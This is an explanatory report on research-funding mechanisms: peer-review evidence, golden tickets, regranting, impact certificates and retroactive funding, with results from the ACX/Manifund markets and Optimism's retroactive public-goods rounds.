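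A natural experiment in medical funding also suggests that scores near the funding cutoff matter little. When the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act brought extra money, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded 165 grants that its ranking would have excluded, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. Wang reports no statistically clear difference between the two groups in citations per dollar.

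### Citations may reward the same prejudice

All of these results use citations to measure the value of research, and those citations come from the same community whose judgment is in question. If researchers in a field underrate a kind of work, they will score it too low as reviewers and cite it too little as authors.

In a simple model, the average score is q + b plus noise, where q is quality and b is the reviewers' shared error. Citations are q + κb plus luck, where κ is the extent to which citing researchers make the same error. If quality and the shared error are unrelated, the covariance between scores and citations is

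Var(q) + κVar(b).

When κ is zero, scores predict citations only because reviewers recognise quality. If κ is positive, scores also predict citations because both reflect the same prejudice, and a reviewer who isn't swayed by it looks like a poor judge. Scores and citations alone can't show how much of the match comes from quality and how much from prejudice.

The distortion could be large. Suppose half of the rejected papers are unconventional and just as good as the rest, but rank 10 percentile points lower in citations because the field neglects them. A lottery would draw half its papers from this group. If ranking by panel mean drew only a fifth of its papers from the group, its selections would average three percentile points higher in citations than the lottery's without being better research. That is nearly half of the gain Wang found, although nobody knows whether the real bias is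 close to this size.

Wang found no sign that neglected work was catching up in the third year. For papers up to 2022, the panel mean's lead over minority support rose from 11.00 points after two years to 12.15 after three. Neglected work might still catch up later, since three years is a short time to overturn a field's assumptions.

Average percentiles also give little weight to rare successes, which golden tickets are supposed to find. Nine papers at the 50th percentile and one at the very top average about 55, less than the average for ten papers at the 60th, even if the top paper transforms the field. Wang therefore makes no claim about exceptional results.

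A funder can reduce this problem by choosing outcomes that depend less on researchers' opinions. Gianchandani wanted to try golden tickets on research close to the market, where success or failure should soon be clear, because a trial in fundamental science might take 15 to 20 years. For example, a funder can test whether a battery holds its charge, and the result does not depend on what reviewers thought of the proposal. Research that mainly produces new ideas has no equally independent test.

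### Results from real funders

The best outcome evidence for individual discretion comes from ARPA-E. In a 2024 study that Wang summarises, Goldstein and Kearney found that programme directors tended to fund proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative. The resulting projects did not perform significantly worse in the short term. This is compatible with Wang's finding on minority support, since a director can read a disputed proposal and judge the supporter's argument, which a formula based on scores can't do. But the result does not show that discretion improved performance, and the study did not compare the directors' choices with a ranking or a lottery that made the same number of awards.

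Golden tickets from Villum's reviewers accounted for 31% of the grants in one round, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a review of 96 publications. The review treats this as a sign that tickets can reduce panels' bias against risky research. However, reviewers use their tickets without knowing one another's scores, so some of the winners might have been funded anyway. Science|Business reports that a sizeable proportion of the successful projects would have failed under a consensus system, but doesn't give a figure.

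Feliciani suggests that reviewers who vote before any discussion may waste their tickets on projects that are sure to win. Reviewers who vote afterwards can avoid this, but may be reluctant to back a project once they learn that everyone else dislikes it. For a funder worried about correlated judgment, the early vote seems the better choice, because a wasted ticket does less harm than the loss of a lone supporter's vote.

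There is still little research on Villum's results. Researchers at Aarhus University interviewed 24 grantees about their experience of the scheme, and a later study that Wang cites examined grantees' perceptions of risk. Neither shows whether ticket holders chose better projects. Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment* reports that the foundation has started an evaluation of the programme, which had made 298 grants by then. If the 31% share held in every round, about 92 of those projects would have had a ticket. If around 60% of projects succeeded, a comparison with the other 206 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so it could detect only a large difference.

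There is even less evidence for regranting. Manifund reports allocating $2 million in 2023 through regranting, impact certificates and an open call combined, mostly to projects in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of regrantors' projects with those a committee or lottery would have chosen.

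A donor could ask regrantors and a committee to choose separately from the same proposals, then compare their choices before any project finished. If the choices largely matched, the regrantors would be adding little variety, whether because both groups had recognised the best work or because both had made the same mistakes. If the choices differed, the donor would still have to fund some of each group's choices to find out whose were better.

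## How do impact certificates and retroactive funding work?

Golden tickets and regranting change who makes the forecast, but someone still has to make it before the work begins. Retroactive funding lets the funder judge the work after it is finished, and impact certificates leave the forecasting to investors.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed certificates of impact in 2014. Anyone who does something good can issue a certificate for it, then keep, divide or sell the certificate. After a sale, the buyer can claim credit for the project's impact, according to the EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*.

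Christiano asked buyers to treat owning a certificate for a good deed as equivalent to having done it. Someone who would spend $100 to make a good deed happen should be equally willing to pay $100 for the certificate after somebody else has done the deed. In one of his examples, investors pay for work on a malaria vaccine and later sell their shares in the certificate to a philanthropist. The system requires the people who did the work to issue the certificate, and to issue only one.

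In 2015 Christiano and Katja Grace, another AI researcher, tried the idea on a small scale. In *$10k of experimental EA funding*, they invited people to offer certificates for sale and planned to buy them over several rounds. An application stayed open in every round unless the applicant withdrew it.

The other founding proposal came from the cryptocurrency world in 2021. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, and Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, wanted to pay for public goods such as free software, which many people use but few have a reason to fund. Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* gives the premise that it is easier to agree on what was useful in the past than on what might be useful in the future. Optimism held its first round of retroactive funding at the end of 2021.

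A retroactive funder can pay whoever did the work without using certificates. But the project then has to cover its costs until the payment arrives. In *Retroactive Funding*, Owocki (2026), who advocates the method, lists the timing of cash flow among its unsolved problems. Optimism hopes that the prospect of later rewards will attract early investors. Christiano's certificates can record what those investors are owed.

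Retroactive funding assumes that the past is easier to judge than the future. The blogger Scott Alexander defends this assumption with two easy cases: penicillin obviously worked, and flying cars obviously didn't (Alexander (2022), in *Impact Markets*). He also gives the harder case of lobbying that prevents a pandemic, where the evidence of success is that nothing happened. The Hypercerts Foundation (2023), which designed a digital form of impact certificate, therefore makes the narrower claim that retroactive funding is preferable only when time resolves some of the uncertainty about a project, and that an ordinary grant is simpler otherwise.

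### From proposal to payout

Manifund's *Impact certificates* gives the example of a hypothetical research team that wants $5,000 to build a model for forecasting pandemics. The team posts a proposal with that sum as its minimum, and investors bid for shares at an auction. Each bidder names an amount of money and a valuation of the whole project. One investor offers $3,000 at a valuation of $6,000, which buys him half of the certificate. If others put up the remaining $2,000 at the same valuation, they own a third and the team keeps a sixth.

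The team then does the work, and investors can trade their shares as they learn about its progress. Three months later the model correctly predicts the course of a pandemic, which helps hospitals prepare. A foundation decides that the project was worth $18,000 and offers to buy every share at that valuation. Ivan sells his half for $9,000, a profit of $6,000, and the team would receive $3,000 for its one-sixth share.

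For legal reasons, Ivan can only donate his profit to charity, so he is more like a regrantor whose budget grows when he chooses well than a venture capitalist. This rule gives people who want an ordinary profit no reason to take part. Manifund also limits investing to accredited investors. A lawyer told Alexander that certificates are unregistered securities, which in the United States are legal to sell to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than $200,000 a year. The investors whose forecasts replace the committee's are therefore wealthy and already interested in giving money away.

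At the auction, Manifund accepts bids starting with the highest valuation until it has sold all the shares. Every winning bidder pays the price set by the lowest winning bid. Manifund's examples, all with the $5,000 minimum, show three possible results.

| Bids | Result |
|---|---|
| $1,000 at a $10,000 valuation, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000 | The first three bidders buy the whole certificate at a $6,000 valuation |
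| $2,000 and $3,000, both at $10,000 | Both bidders succeed and own half between them; the other half goes on sale at the same valuation |
| $2,000 and $2,000, both at $5,000 | The bids total less than $5,000, so nobody pays and the project doesn't go ahead |

In the first case, the investor who bid $3,000 at a valuation of $8,000 receives half of the certificate instead of three-eighths.

The minimum protects investors from paying for only part of a project that is useless until it is complete. Alexander recommends this kind of rule, called an assurance contract, and gives the example of a charity that must spend $500,000 on a factory before it can make any medicine. A lone investor who paid $400,000 would get nothing.

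He also shows why separate stages of a project need separate certificates. Suppose a charity raises $1 million to cure malaria in Senegal, then sells another $9 million of the same shares to expand across West Africa. The first stage produces $5 million of benefit and the expansion produces none. An investor who rightly funded all of the first stage and none of the expansion owns a tenth of the shares and gets back $500,000, half the original investment.

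When the work is over, the retroactive funders have to price it. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* set out a procedure for a 2024 round linked to ACX Grants, the grants programme of Alexander's blog. Manifund would send each funder the project descriptions and the founders' progress reports. Each funder would value the projects in its own way and make offers, which investors could accept or refuse.

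Manifund urged funders to publish their valuation methods in advance, since investors can't price a share without some idea of what a success will earn. A fixed price, such as $1,000 for every life saved, is the easiest to predict, but Alexander worries that founders will do only the minimum needed to qualify. For less measurable work he suggests looser prices, such as $500,000 for an important insight into AI alignment and $100,000 for a minor one.

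A funder with few rivals could also try to play investors off against one another. Alexander describes Buterin's proposed solution, in which the funder announces one valuation and buys any share at that valuation. At a valuation of $5 million, anyone with a 1% share could sell it for $50,000.

### Recording who owns what

Before paying, a buyer needs to know which work a certificate covers and whether somebody has already sold the same claim. Hypercerts, the Hypercerts Foundation's version, are tokens on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain jointly. Each one records who did the work, what they did and when, the kinds of effect it covers, the period over which those effects count, and the owner's rights.

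A hypercert records the work someone did, such as protecting 200 trees in 2022, but not how much good it did. The owner could publish an estimate that this work removed five tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an auditor who found some of the trees unhealthy could publish an estimate of four. Both estimates stay attached to the same claim, so later buyers can compare them.

Owners can split a hypercert or merge several into one. A group that issued a certificate for each quarter of its work on a program might merge them when the first version is ready, because buyers can judge a finished program more easily than three months of programming. The owner of a certificate for planting trees can sell the trees' effect on carbon dioxide separately from their effect on wildlife, though the rules don't allow anyone to exclude harmful effects from a certificate. A buyer can also retire a hypercert, which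 prevents any further sale.

The system depends on no two hypercerts covering the same work, but users can create them with any text, on several blockchains. The foundation's software is meant to help evaluators find overlapping claims and decide which to trust. A public record makes double sales easier to discover, but it can't prevent them or prove that the work took place.

A certificate also cannot transfer all the credit for a project. As Alexander points out, buying the certificate for a malaria cure would not persuade Harvard to make the buyer head of its biology department. People might also resent a billionaire who claimed to have built a water pump that a young Kenyan had made. He considers an alternative in which certificates carry only the credit for funding the work, and the founders keep the credit for doing it.

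### What must a success pay?

Suppose a project costs $50,000. An investor gives it a 30% chance of success, expects no payment if it fails and wants an average return of 20%. The investor must therefore receive $60,000 on average. Because the payment comes in only 30% of cases, it has to be $60,000/0.3, or $200,000.

In general, if C is the cost, r the required return and p the investor's estimate of the chance of success, the payment on success must be at least

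R = C(1+r)/p.

Three things can raise the price. If the founders keep a fifth of the certificate, the investor receives only 80% of the payment, so the whole certificate must be worth $250,000. The price is the same if the investor buys the whole certificate but sees only an 80% chance that the retroactive funder will keep its promise. If the investor wants a return of 20% a year and the payment comes after three years, the price is $288,000.

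Prospective grants would cost less if the funder could choose projects equally well. A funder that gave $50,000 each to many projects with a 30% chance of success would spend about $167,000 per success, compared with $200,000 under the certificate. The difference is the investor's return. Write p_f for the success rate of the projects the funder would choose itself and p_i for that of the investor's choices. Certificates are cheaper per success only if

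p_i > (1+r)p_f.

An investor who wants a 20% return must therefore pick winners more than 1.2 times as often as the funder. If the funder's own choices succeeded only 15% of the time, it would be spending about $333,000 per success, and both sides would gain from any price between $200,000 and that figure. (The comparison leaves out two smaller advantages for the retroactive funder, which can keep its money invested until the payout and need not examine projects that have plainly failed.)

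The calculation also assumes that the payment doesn't depend on how much other people invest, but it does when a funder sets aside a fixed pot. In Alexander's example of a $1 million pot, investors break even on average if they buy $1 million of certificates, but get back only a tenth of their money if they buy $10 million. He would prefer a funder so much larger than the market that it could pay for every deserving project. Even then, a new chief executive or a change of priorities could make existing certificates worthless.

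### Who keeps the gain?

The investor needs a price of at least $200,000, but a retroactive funder may value the success at much more, say $500,000. With a 30% chance of success, the project is then worth $150,000 on average and costs $50,000, so the expected gain is $100,000. The table shows who receives this gain under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Funder | Investor | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
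| Prospective grant of $50,000 | $100,000 | none | $0 |
| Investor buys the whole certificate for $50,000; success pays $200,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Investor buys the whole certificate for $50,000; success pays $500,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Founders sell 40% for $50,000; success pays $500,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $90,000 |

A funder that pays the full value of every success keeps none of the gain. A commenter raised this objection on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*. The commenter withdrew a specific criticism after remembering the details of Manifund's scheme, but remained sceptical and gave this example. Alice needs $1 for a project that will predictably be worth $10 to funders. With a grant, the funder spends $1 and has $9 left for other work. In an impact market, Alice can pay the $1 herself, keep the whole certificate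 and sell it for $10.

The commenter suggested paying the cost divided by the original chance of success, then rejected this too. In the running example, the payment would be $167,000, which gives the investor no return. The formula would also pay the same for a modest success as for a great one with the same cost and odds, and pay more for projects whose founders spent more.

Manifund's supporters replied that nobody had asked retroactive funders to pay the full value of a success. A funder can indeed refuse to pay more than an equally good result would cost elsewhere, which would bring the price closer to the second row of the table. But if it pays too little, investors will stop buying certificates.

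Alexander doesn't think any way of pricing the first sale solves the problem. If founders sell shares at cost, the gain goes to the first buyers, who could resell a $100 share in an obviously good project for $499. If founders hold an auction, they can become rich. He mentions an AI safety researcher on an ordinary engineer's salary whose work the big foundations might value at $10 million a year. Paying that full value would cost the foundations many times more for the same research, although high rewards might also draw talented people away from commercial work.

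Under Alexander's compromise, investors compete by accepting smaller shares instead of offering higher prices. In the running example, competition would drive the share down to 40%, which is worth $200,000 after a success. The founders would keep the other 60% as a mark of credit, but retroactive funders would agree not to buy it, so the funder would keep the $300,000 it would have cost. Alexander calls this "kind of a hack", because founders who can't sell their shares have little reason to bargain for more of them.

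The objection matters most for projects that the funder would have supported anyway. Christiano noticed this in his original proposal. If some physicists would do useful cosmology as part of their normal work, a cosmology funder who buys their certificates gets nothing for the money. He guessed that so many cheap opportunities were being missed that the benefit of finding them would outweigh such payments.

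For a funder worried about correlated judgment, the main purpose of retroactive funding is to support projects it would otherwise overlook. If the funder would have rejected the project in the table, its gain from a grant would have been zero, so even paying the full $500,000 would leave it no worse off. The 2024 ACX round sensibly separated overlooked projects from the others. Some applicants received direct grants, and the organisers offered the impact market to the rest, so every project in the market was one that the grant-maker had already considered and not funded.

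### Projects that might do harm

An investor can lose no more than the price of the certificate, however much damage the project does. Suppose a project has an equal chance of doing $100,000 of good or $200,000 of harm, so that on average it does $50,000 of harm. If a retroactive funder pays $100,000 for the good result and nobody charges the investor for the bad one, the certificate is still worth $50,000 on average. Any investor who buys it for less expects a profit, even if everyone agrees that the project should not go ahead.

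Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022) make this their main argument in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*. They worry most about efforts to prevent human extinction, where well-meant work can backfire. Their examples include dangerous experiments in machine learning or virology, publicity for hazardous information, and projects that intensify competition between AI companies.

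A grantee who receives money in advance doesn't pay for damage their project causes either. But an altruistic grant-maker counts possible harm against a proposal before funding it, whereas a profit-seeking investor has no reason to.

Some grant-makers misjudge risks, and one is enough to launch a bad project. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that impact markets make this problem worse because the most generous future buyer sets the price. If nine retroactive funders refuse to reward reckless work but a tenth is willing to, the certificate keeps nearly all its value. Investors therefore have a reason to look for the one funder who would pay if the project succeeded. The team behind one early impact market replied that anyone with money and a large following can already reward whatever they like, and doubted that investors would invest much in a project that no major funder clearly wanted.

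Short selling, a bet that a price will fall, doesn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well and earning $1 million, its certificate is worth $100,000. As one commenter on the post observed, anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average. That price accurately forecasts the payout but doesn't account for the harm.

### Can funders remove the incentive?

One proposed remedy is for retroactive funders to look back at a project's expected value before it started. Denis Drescher, who helped develop an early impact market, proposed a measure called attributed impact. As a comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* explains, attributed impact can never exceed the value that market participants expected beforehand. The project in the last example had an expected value of −$50,000, so a funder who followed this rule would pay nothing for it, even if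 it turned out well.

Read literally, however, the rule also stops investors from backing harmless long shots. The $50,000 project with a 30% chance of producing $500,000 was worth $150,000 beforehand. If that is the most a success can earn, the investor receives $45,000 on average and won't pay the $50,000 cost. If a project has a chance p of producing value V, the payment is capped at pV and averages p²V, so investors receive a smaller share of the expected value when success is less likely. Yet impact markets are supposed to find bold projects that most people expect to fail.

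Other payment rules avoid this. A funder could refuse to pay for projects with a negative expected value and pay the others in full. Or it could divide a project's expected value by its chance of success and pay that amount if the project succeeds. The table shows the investor's average receipts, before costs, under each rule.

| Project | Expected value | Pay full value of any success | Never pay more than expected value | Pay in full unless expected value is negative | Pay expected value ÷ chance of success |
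|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | $150,000 | $150,000 | $45,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% chance of $100,000, otherwise −$200,000 | −$50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50% chance of $100,000, otherwise −$90,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The last rule gives investors the right incentive in all three cases, because on average they receive a project's expected value whenever it is positive. But the funder must estimate what the chances of success and harm were before the project began, which is the kind of forecast it hoped to leave to the market. A funder that only refuses projects with a negative expected value needs a less exact forecast, but it still overpays for dangerous projects whose expected value is barely positive.

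Hindsight could distort any of these estimates. In the second project, the real chance of harm was 50%. If the project turned out well, a funder who then estimated the original risk at below one in three would conclude that it had been worth doing and pay for it. An investor who expects this mistake will buy the certificate at the start. A funder could guard against the mistake by recording its estimate of the risk before the work begins. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that enough funders would follow any complicated rule, because a slogan such as "you should buy impact that you like" spreads more easily.

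The operator of a market can also vet projects before listing them. Alexander thinks spotting possible harm is somewhat easier than predicting success, but he admits that it requires the operator to judge projects well, a skill impact markets were meant to make less necessary. Vetting is impossible in a fully decentralised market, where nobody can remove a certificate or shut the market down, and Ofer and Cotton-Barratt find such markets especially worrying. They would also bar retroactive payments to people who set up impact markets, since those people would otherwise profit if their market did good and lose little if it did harm.

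Commenters on their post suggested making investors pay for damage. In one version, everyone involved in a project deposits money that the retroactive funder can destroy if the project turns out harmful. A deposit of $100,000 would eliminate the investor's expected profit on the project with an equal chance of $100,000 of good and $200,000 of harm. But deposits become impractical when harm is unlikely but severe. Alexander describes a $1 million project with a 75% chance of earning $5 million and a 25% chance of doing $100 million of damage. The investor expects a profit of $2.75 million, so the deposit would have to be $11 million, eleven times the project's cost.

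Compulsory insurance would spare small investors from finding such sums. Insurers would estimate the risk in advance, and a trusted board would assess any damage afterwards. A fair premium for the project with $200,000 of possible harm would be $100,000, twice what its certificate is worth, so nobody would fund it. But a project's founders would have to buy the insurance before starting work, when many might not yet plan to sell a certificate. And no insurer could cover a catastrophe that exceeded its assets, the kind of harm that concerns Ofer and Cotton-Barratt most.

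The Hypercerts Foundation advises in its white paper against retroactive funding wherever significant harm is possible, because an open system can't impose penalties after the fact. This is the safest of the remedies, but it would exclude much useful work in risky fields. A less drastic option is to combine retroactive funding with vetting, so that a panel rejects dangerous projects in advance and investors judge only how promising the others are. Every project would still be subject to the panel's shared errors about danger, but not to its tastes in research.

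## What happened when retroactive funding was tried?

Alexander and Manifund have run small charitable markets in which investors bought impact certificates. Optimism ran a much larger programme that paid directly for finished work, without certificates.

### Eighteen forecasting projects

In March 2023, Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, and the prediction-market company Manifold Markets opened an impact market for projects to improve forecasting. They promised to buy at least $20,000 of certificates six months later. Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants* invited other buyers to join, but Alexander later described the market as having only one buyer. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects.

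In Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results*, Alexander reports that five judges, including him, valued each project, and the organisers offered to buy the whole certificate at the median valuation. At those prices only one project made a profit. Benjamin Cosman had paid $300 for the entire certificate of a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. Sixty students came instead of the expected ten, and the median valuation was $7,500. The other 17 projects had attracted $32,920, and their median valuations totalled $13,625.

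Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then raised their offers for two other projects they especially liked. That brought the number of profitable projects to three and the total payout to about $31,000. Alexander gives the number of investors for some of the projects, but not the total.

| Project | Investors | Return on each dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| University course | 1 | $25.00 |
| Student forecasting tournament | 3 | $1.84, for the largest investor |
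| Tool for deciding how much to bet | 6 | $1.73 |
| Study of long-term forecasts | 4 | $0.67 |
| The other 14 projects | no figure | less than $1, sometimes nothing |

Some of the $31,000 went to founders who had kept shares. Two of these founders earned a total of $4,324, so investors as a group got back at most about $26,800 and lost at least 19% of their money.

Alexander scored the trial 4 out of 10. Projects got funded and nobody found a loophole, but he and Chen doubted many of the investors' choices. He called this "pretty damning", because the investors' job was to find projects that the final buyers would value. The investors spent the most, $8,000, on subsidies for real-money prediction markets, which the judges saw little need for. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a prediction-market dashboard laid out like a newspaper, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The founder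 built it with his own money, and the judges later valued it at $6,000, which would have made it the second most successful project. Alexander points out that in an ordinary grant round the founder could have asked for his costs.

Finished work also proved harder to judge than the theory suggests. In a rough calculation, Alexander valued the Maryland course at about $100,000 if a few of its students became committed donors or took up useful careers. Most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000. They knew how many students had attended, but most of the benefit still lay in the future.

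The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's plan to fund investigative journalism in India through a blockchain impact market. Four recommended fairly small sums. The fifth, Marcus Abramovitch, who was chosen as a judge because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000. The median recommendation was $1,000, but the mean would have been at least $10,000. Alexander thought the trial had failed Mehta, because his project was unfinished and the judges had to guess its prospects just as a grant panel would. Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor the choice of taking the $1,000 or waiting for a later valuation of anything from nothing to $10,000.

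The organisers also had conflicts of interest. Chen was an investor in the betting tool, a judge of it and one of the buyers, and the tool served his own company's website. Alexander disclosed this and allowed it, partly because the round was only a test.

Manifund, the charity that grew out of the experiment, rated its 2023 certificate work more favorably, at 7 out of 10. By the end of that year it had completed two rounds and started three more. It judged that certificates were working as intended but had not yet found a market.

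### The 2024 round

In the 2024 round, more than 50 proposals that had not received a direct ACX grant went on sale. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* lists four funders that had "expressed interest" in paying for successes: the following year's ACX Grants, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. A longer list included the Animal Welfare Fund. Together they gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year, but their expressions of interest did not commit them to any sum.

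The funders agreed on a way to set prices. Each would take the grant it would have made before the project began and divide it by the project's chance of success. A fund that would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of success would pay $40,000 for the certificate if it succeeded. An investor who had paid $20,000 would therefore profit on average only if the true chance was above 50%.

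The rule starts from a grant the fund would have made, so it gives no price for a project the fund would have rejected. That was awkward in a market of projects that Alexander had already passed over. The other funders might have liked some of them, but investors had to guess which.

Manifund planned to collect the funders' valuations at the end of 2024. Neither Manifund nor the funders appear to have published the final payments. This round had several established buyers and about three times as many projects as the first, so its results would have been the best available evidence on philanthropic impact markets.

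### Manifund's retrospective

In late 2026, one of Manifund's founders concluded that its plan to prove the value of impact markets through small demonstrations had failed. He had proposed a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, and nobody signed up. Few people have the skills of a good early-stage investor, and coordinating founders, investors, judges and buyers isn't worthwhile when the sums are small. The first round had also left Manifund with nothing to do for six months while the project founders worked, and it took up regranting during that time.

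He still considers impact markets the best known system for coordinating philanthropy at scale, and thinks language models may make unusual assets cheaper to price. There is little evidence for this. Fixed costs matter less in a larger market, but the investors in 2023 also chose projects that the buyers didn't want, and more money would not necessarily correct that.

His alternative is for founders to set up ordinary companies, or public benefit corporations, whose charters include a social purpose. Small charitable funders would buy shares early. If the work succeeded, a large funder could pay the company a prize or buy shares at a higher price, which would let the early backers cash out. Company law already settles who owns what and who gets paid, so nobody would need a new kind of certificate. However, shares are also claims on a company's commercial income, so investors might prefer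 projects with paying customers to research that anyone can use for free.

Many organisations that Manifund wants to support are already nonprofits and can't sell shares, so it plans to run demonstrations for them with pretend money. In these, it will publish its own estimates of how much good various projects and funds have done.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism pays in OP, its own digital token. Its first round, in 2021, had 24 voters. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* reports that they could not tell how much more one project had achieved than another. The second round had about 70 voters and 195 recipients. Each project needed a nomination from a voter, and its award depended on the mean of the amounts voters proposed. The table covers the later rounds.

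| Round | OP paid | Projects paid | Voters | What they voted on | Median award | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2023) | 30M | 501 | 145 | Amounts for any of 643 projects | 45,000 | 663,000 |
| 4 (2024) | 10M | 230 | 108 | Which of 16 measures of use should count | 13,000 | 500,000 (a cap) |
| 5 (2024) | 8M | 79 | 111 | The 20–30 projects in one category | 93,000 | 235,000 |
| 6 (2024) | 2.4M | 60–90 on the ballot | 138 | The 20–30 projects in one category | no figure | 88,000 |
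| Season 7 (2025): applications | 6.6M in five months | 200 | no figure | Formulas for scoring projects | 9,000 | 330,000 |
| Season 7 (2025): developer tools | 6.6M in five months | 97 | no figure | Formulas for scoring projects | 25,000 | 356,000 |

In round 3, Optimism replaced the mean with the median, which makes it harder for a few colluding voters to raise an award. A project also needed at least 17 votes and a median above 1,500 OP. Applicants who feared missing the vote minimum lobbied voters. In one small, unrepresentative poll, voters reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) quotes a participant who found the round "a bit like a popularity contest". Voters also complained that there were too many projects to review, and that they could not compare projects because applicants chose their own measures of success.

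In Round 4, voters therefore no longer voted on individual projects. They chose which measures should count, such as the number of trusted users or the fees users had paid, and a formula turned their choices into awards. In a survey reported in *Retro Funding 4*, 71% of the voters who responded considered this more accurate than reviewing projects one by one. But the measures did not capture quality and undervalued some of the newest kinds of software.

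Much of the work in round 5 was too technical to judge by counting users, so Optimism returned to votes on projects. It gave each voter a single category and brought in outside experts. Round 6 used a similar method for work on Optimism's own governance. In Season 7, voters chose among complete scoring formulas, which Optimism then applied every month. Four years earlier, it had asked people what each project was worth.

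### What the votes reveal

Most of the voting analysis comes from Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, which collects data on open-source software. The group has a stake in the programme. It received 128,000 OP in round 3 and 124,000 in round 6, and it built the Season 7 formulas whose results it later helped to evaluate. Cervone is open about the awards and often critical of the programme.

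*Opening the RetroPGF ballot box* (Cervone, 2024) examined 21,813 votes from round 3, about 34 per project. Well-known projects tended to have higher median votes, and those without determined opponents did best. Cervone warned that the programme could become a "Keynesian beauty contest", in which judges try to pick what other judges will pick.

The median also gave lukewarm voters considerable power. A project called Modular Crypto received 50 votes, 18 of them for more than 25,000 OP, but the other 32 were small and kept its median low. A lone supporter has even less influence under this rule than in a panel that averages its scores, as Mehta also found. But one extra vote of zero cut the median for Immunefi, a security platform, from 165,000 OP to 130,000 OP, although the average zero vote cost a project only about 2,000 OP.

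Optimism then had to rescale the medians to fit its budget, which gives voters a reason to mark down rivals. Suppose there are 100 tokens to share and three projects each have a median of 40. The total is 120, so each project receives about 33. If supporters of the first project can push the second one's median down to 20, the total falls to 100 and their favourite receives 40. The paper *A social choice analysis of Optimism's retroactive project funding* recommends a voting rule under which nobody can gain by misstating a preference.

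Awards in round 3 were flat, meaning that the best projects received only modestly more than average ones. The top 1% received about six times the median award. Cervone reports in *Opening up the ballot box again (RF4 edition)* that the first round run by Filecoin, another blockchain network, was similarly flat. Flat awards favour small applicants. Protocol Guild, which represents over 100 full-time contributors to Ethereum, received the largest award in round 3, but it came to only about 6,000 OP per person, while individual applicants averaged 15,000.

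Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*, which compares awards in rounds 3 and 5, suggests that applicants did better by splitting their work into several entries than by submitting it whole. Three large projects, Protocol Guild, go-ethereum and Solidity, lost half or more of their earlier awards. Upnode submitted three entries and went from 62,000 OP to 285,000, and Nethermind submitted two and went from 248,000 to 438,000. The average award rose by about 70% between the two rounds, which accounts for nearly all of Nethermind's gain but much less of Upnode's.

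Round 5 is the most useful for studying agreement, because about half of its voters were experts, classified mainly by their record of writing code. The experts agreed on which projects were best but not on how much each deserved. Non-experts agreed less about the best projects and spread the money more evenly. If only experts had voted, go-ethereum would have received 146,000 OP more, a rise of over 60%. When voters later saw both sets of results, about 80% of those surveyed preferred the experts' results, according to Cervone's notes.

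Research and development had the most evenly sized awards of the three categories, although Cervone had expected a few very large ones because breakthroughs are rare and valuable. Experts and non-experts also differed least in this category. He suspects that even the experts struggled to tell the projects apart.

The voting software may have influenced these patterns too. In round 5, 80% of voters gave something to every project in their category, but in round 6 only 12% did. Cervone notes in *Opening up the ballot box (RF6 edition)* that the default setting in round 6 gave most of the money to a voter's favourites. Voters may also have learned from the earlier round, or held stronger opinions about governance work.

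Visibility also seems to have influenced awards in Round 6. Open Source Observer's reports on voting won 88,000 OP, the largest award of the round. The data system behind them, which Cervone considers a much bigger piece of work, won 36,000 OP. He thinks the reports won more because voters read them but never see the system.

Optimism told voters in these two rounds to skip any project they had an interest in. Voters declared 19 conflicts among 2,926 votes in round 5 (0.6%) and 79 among 4,170 in round 6 (1.9%). These figures include only the conflicts that voters chose to declare. The voters were a fairly close-knit group. *Optimism Badgeholder On-Chain Analysis* found that those in the first three rounds were more likely than typical active users to build software and to take part in other blockchain organisations.

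### Why Optimism stopped

Cervone's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* concluded after five rounds that nobody yet had the data to show that retroactive funding produces better outcomes. Optimism tried to collect that data in Season 7 by tracking what happened to the projects it paid.

Deposits in the participating applications rose by $800 million, or 21%, between January and June 2025. Two of the largest, Uniswap and Morpho, attracted more than $1 billion between them, while deposits in the rest fell by $235 million.

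In the first half of 2025, Optimism also earned more than it awarded to application developers, but less than it awarded to application developers and developer tools combined. It earned 3,177 ether, Ethereum's currency, and paid application developers the equivalent of 2,713. That is 1.17 ether of income for each one spent, compared with 0.56 after round 4. Income had fallen slightly since then, so the improvement came entirely from lower spending. Including the similar sum that went to developer tools would lower the ratio to about 0.6. Much of the income would presumably have arrived without any awards.

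*S7 ROI Summary & Learnings*, the official summary, called the programme's return "unclear". It announced that the following season's budgets would fall from 8 million OP each to 3.65 million for developer tools and 1.35 million for applications.

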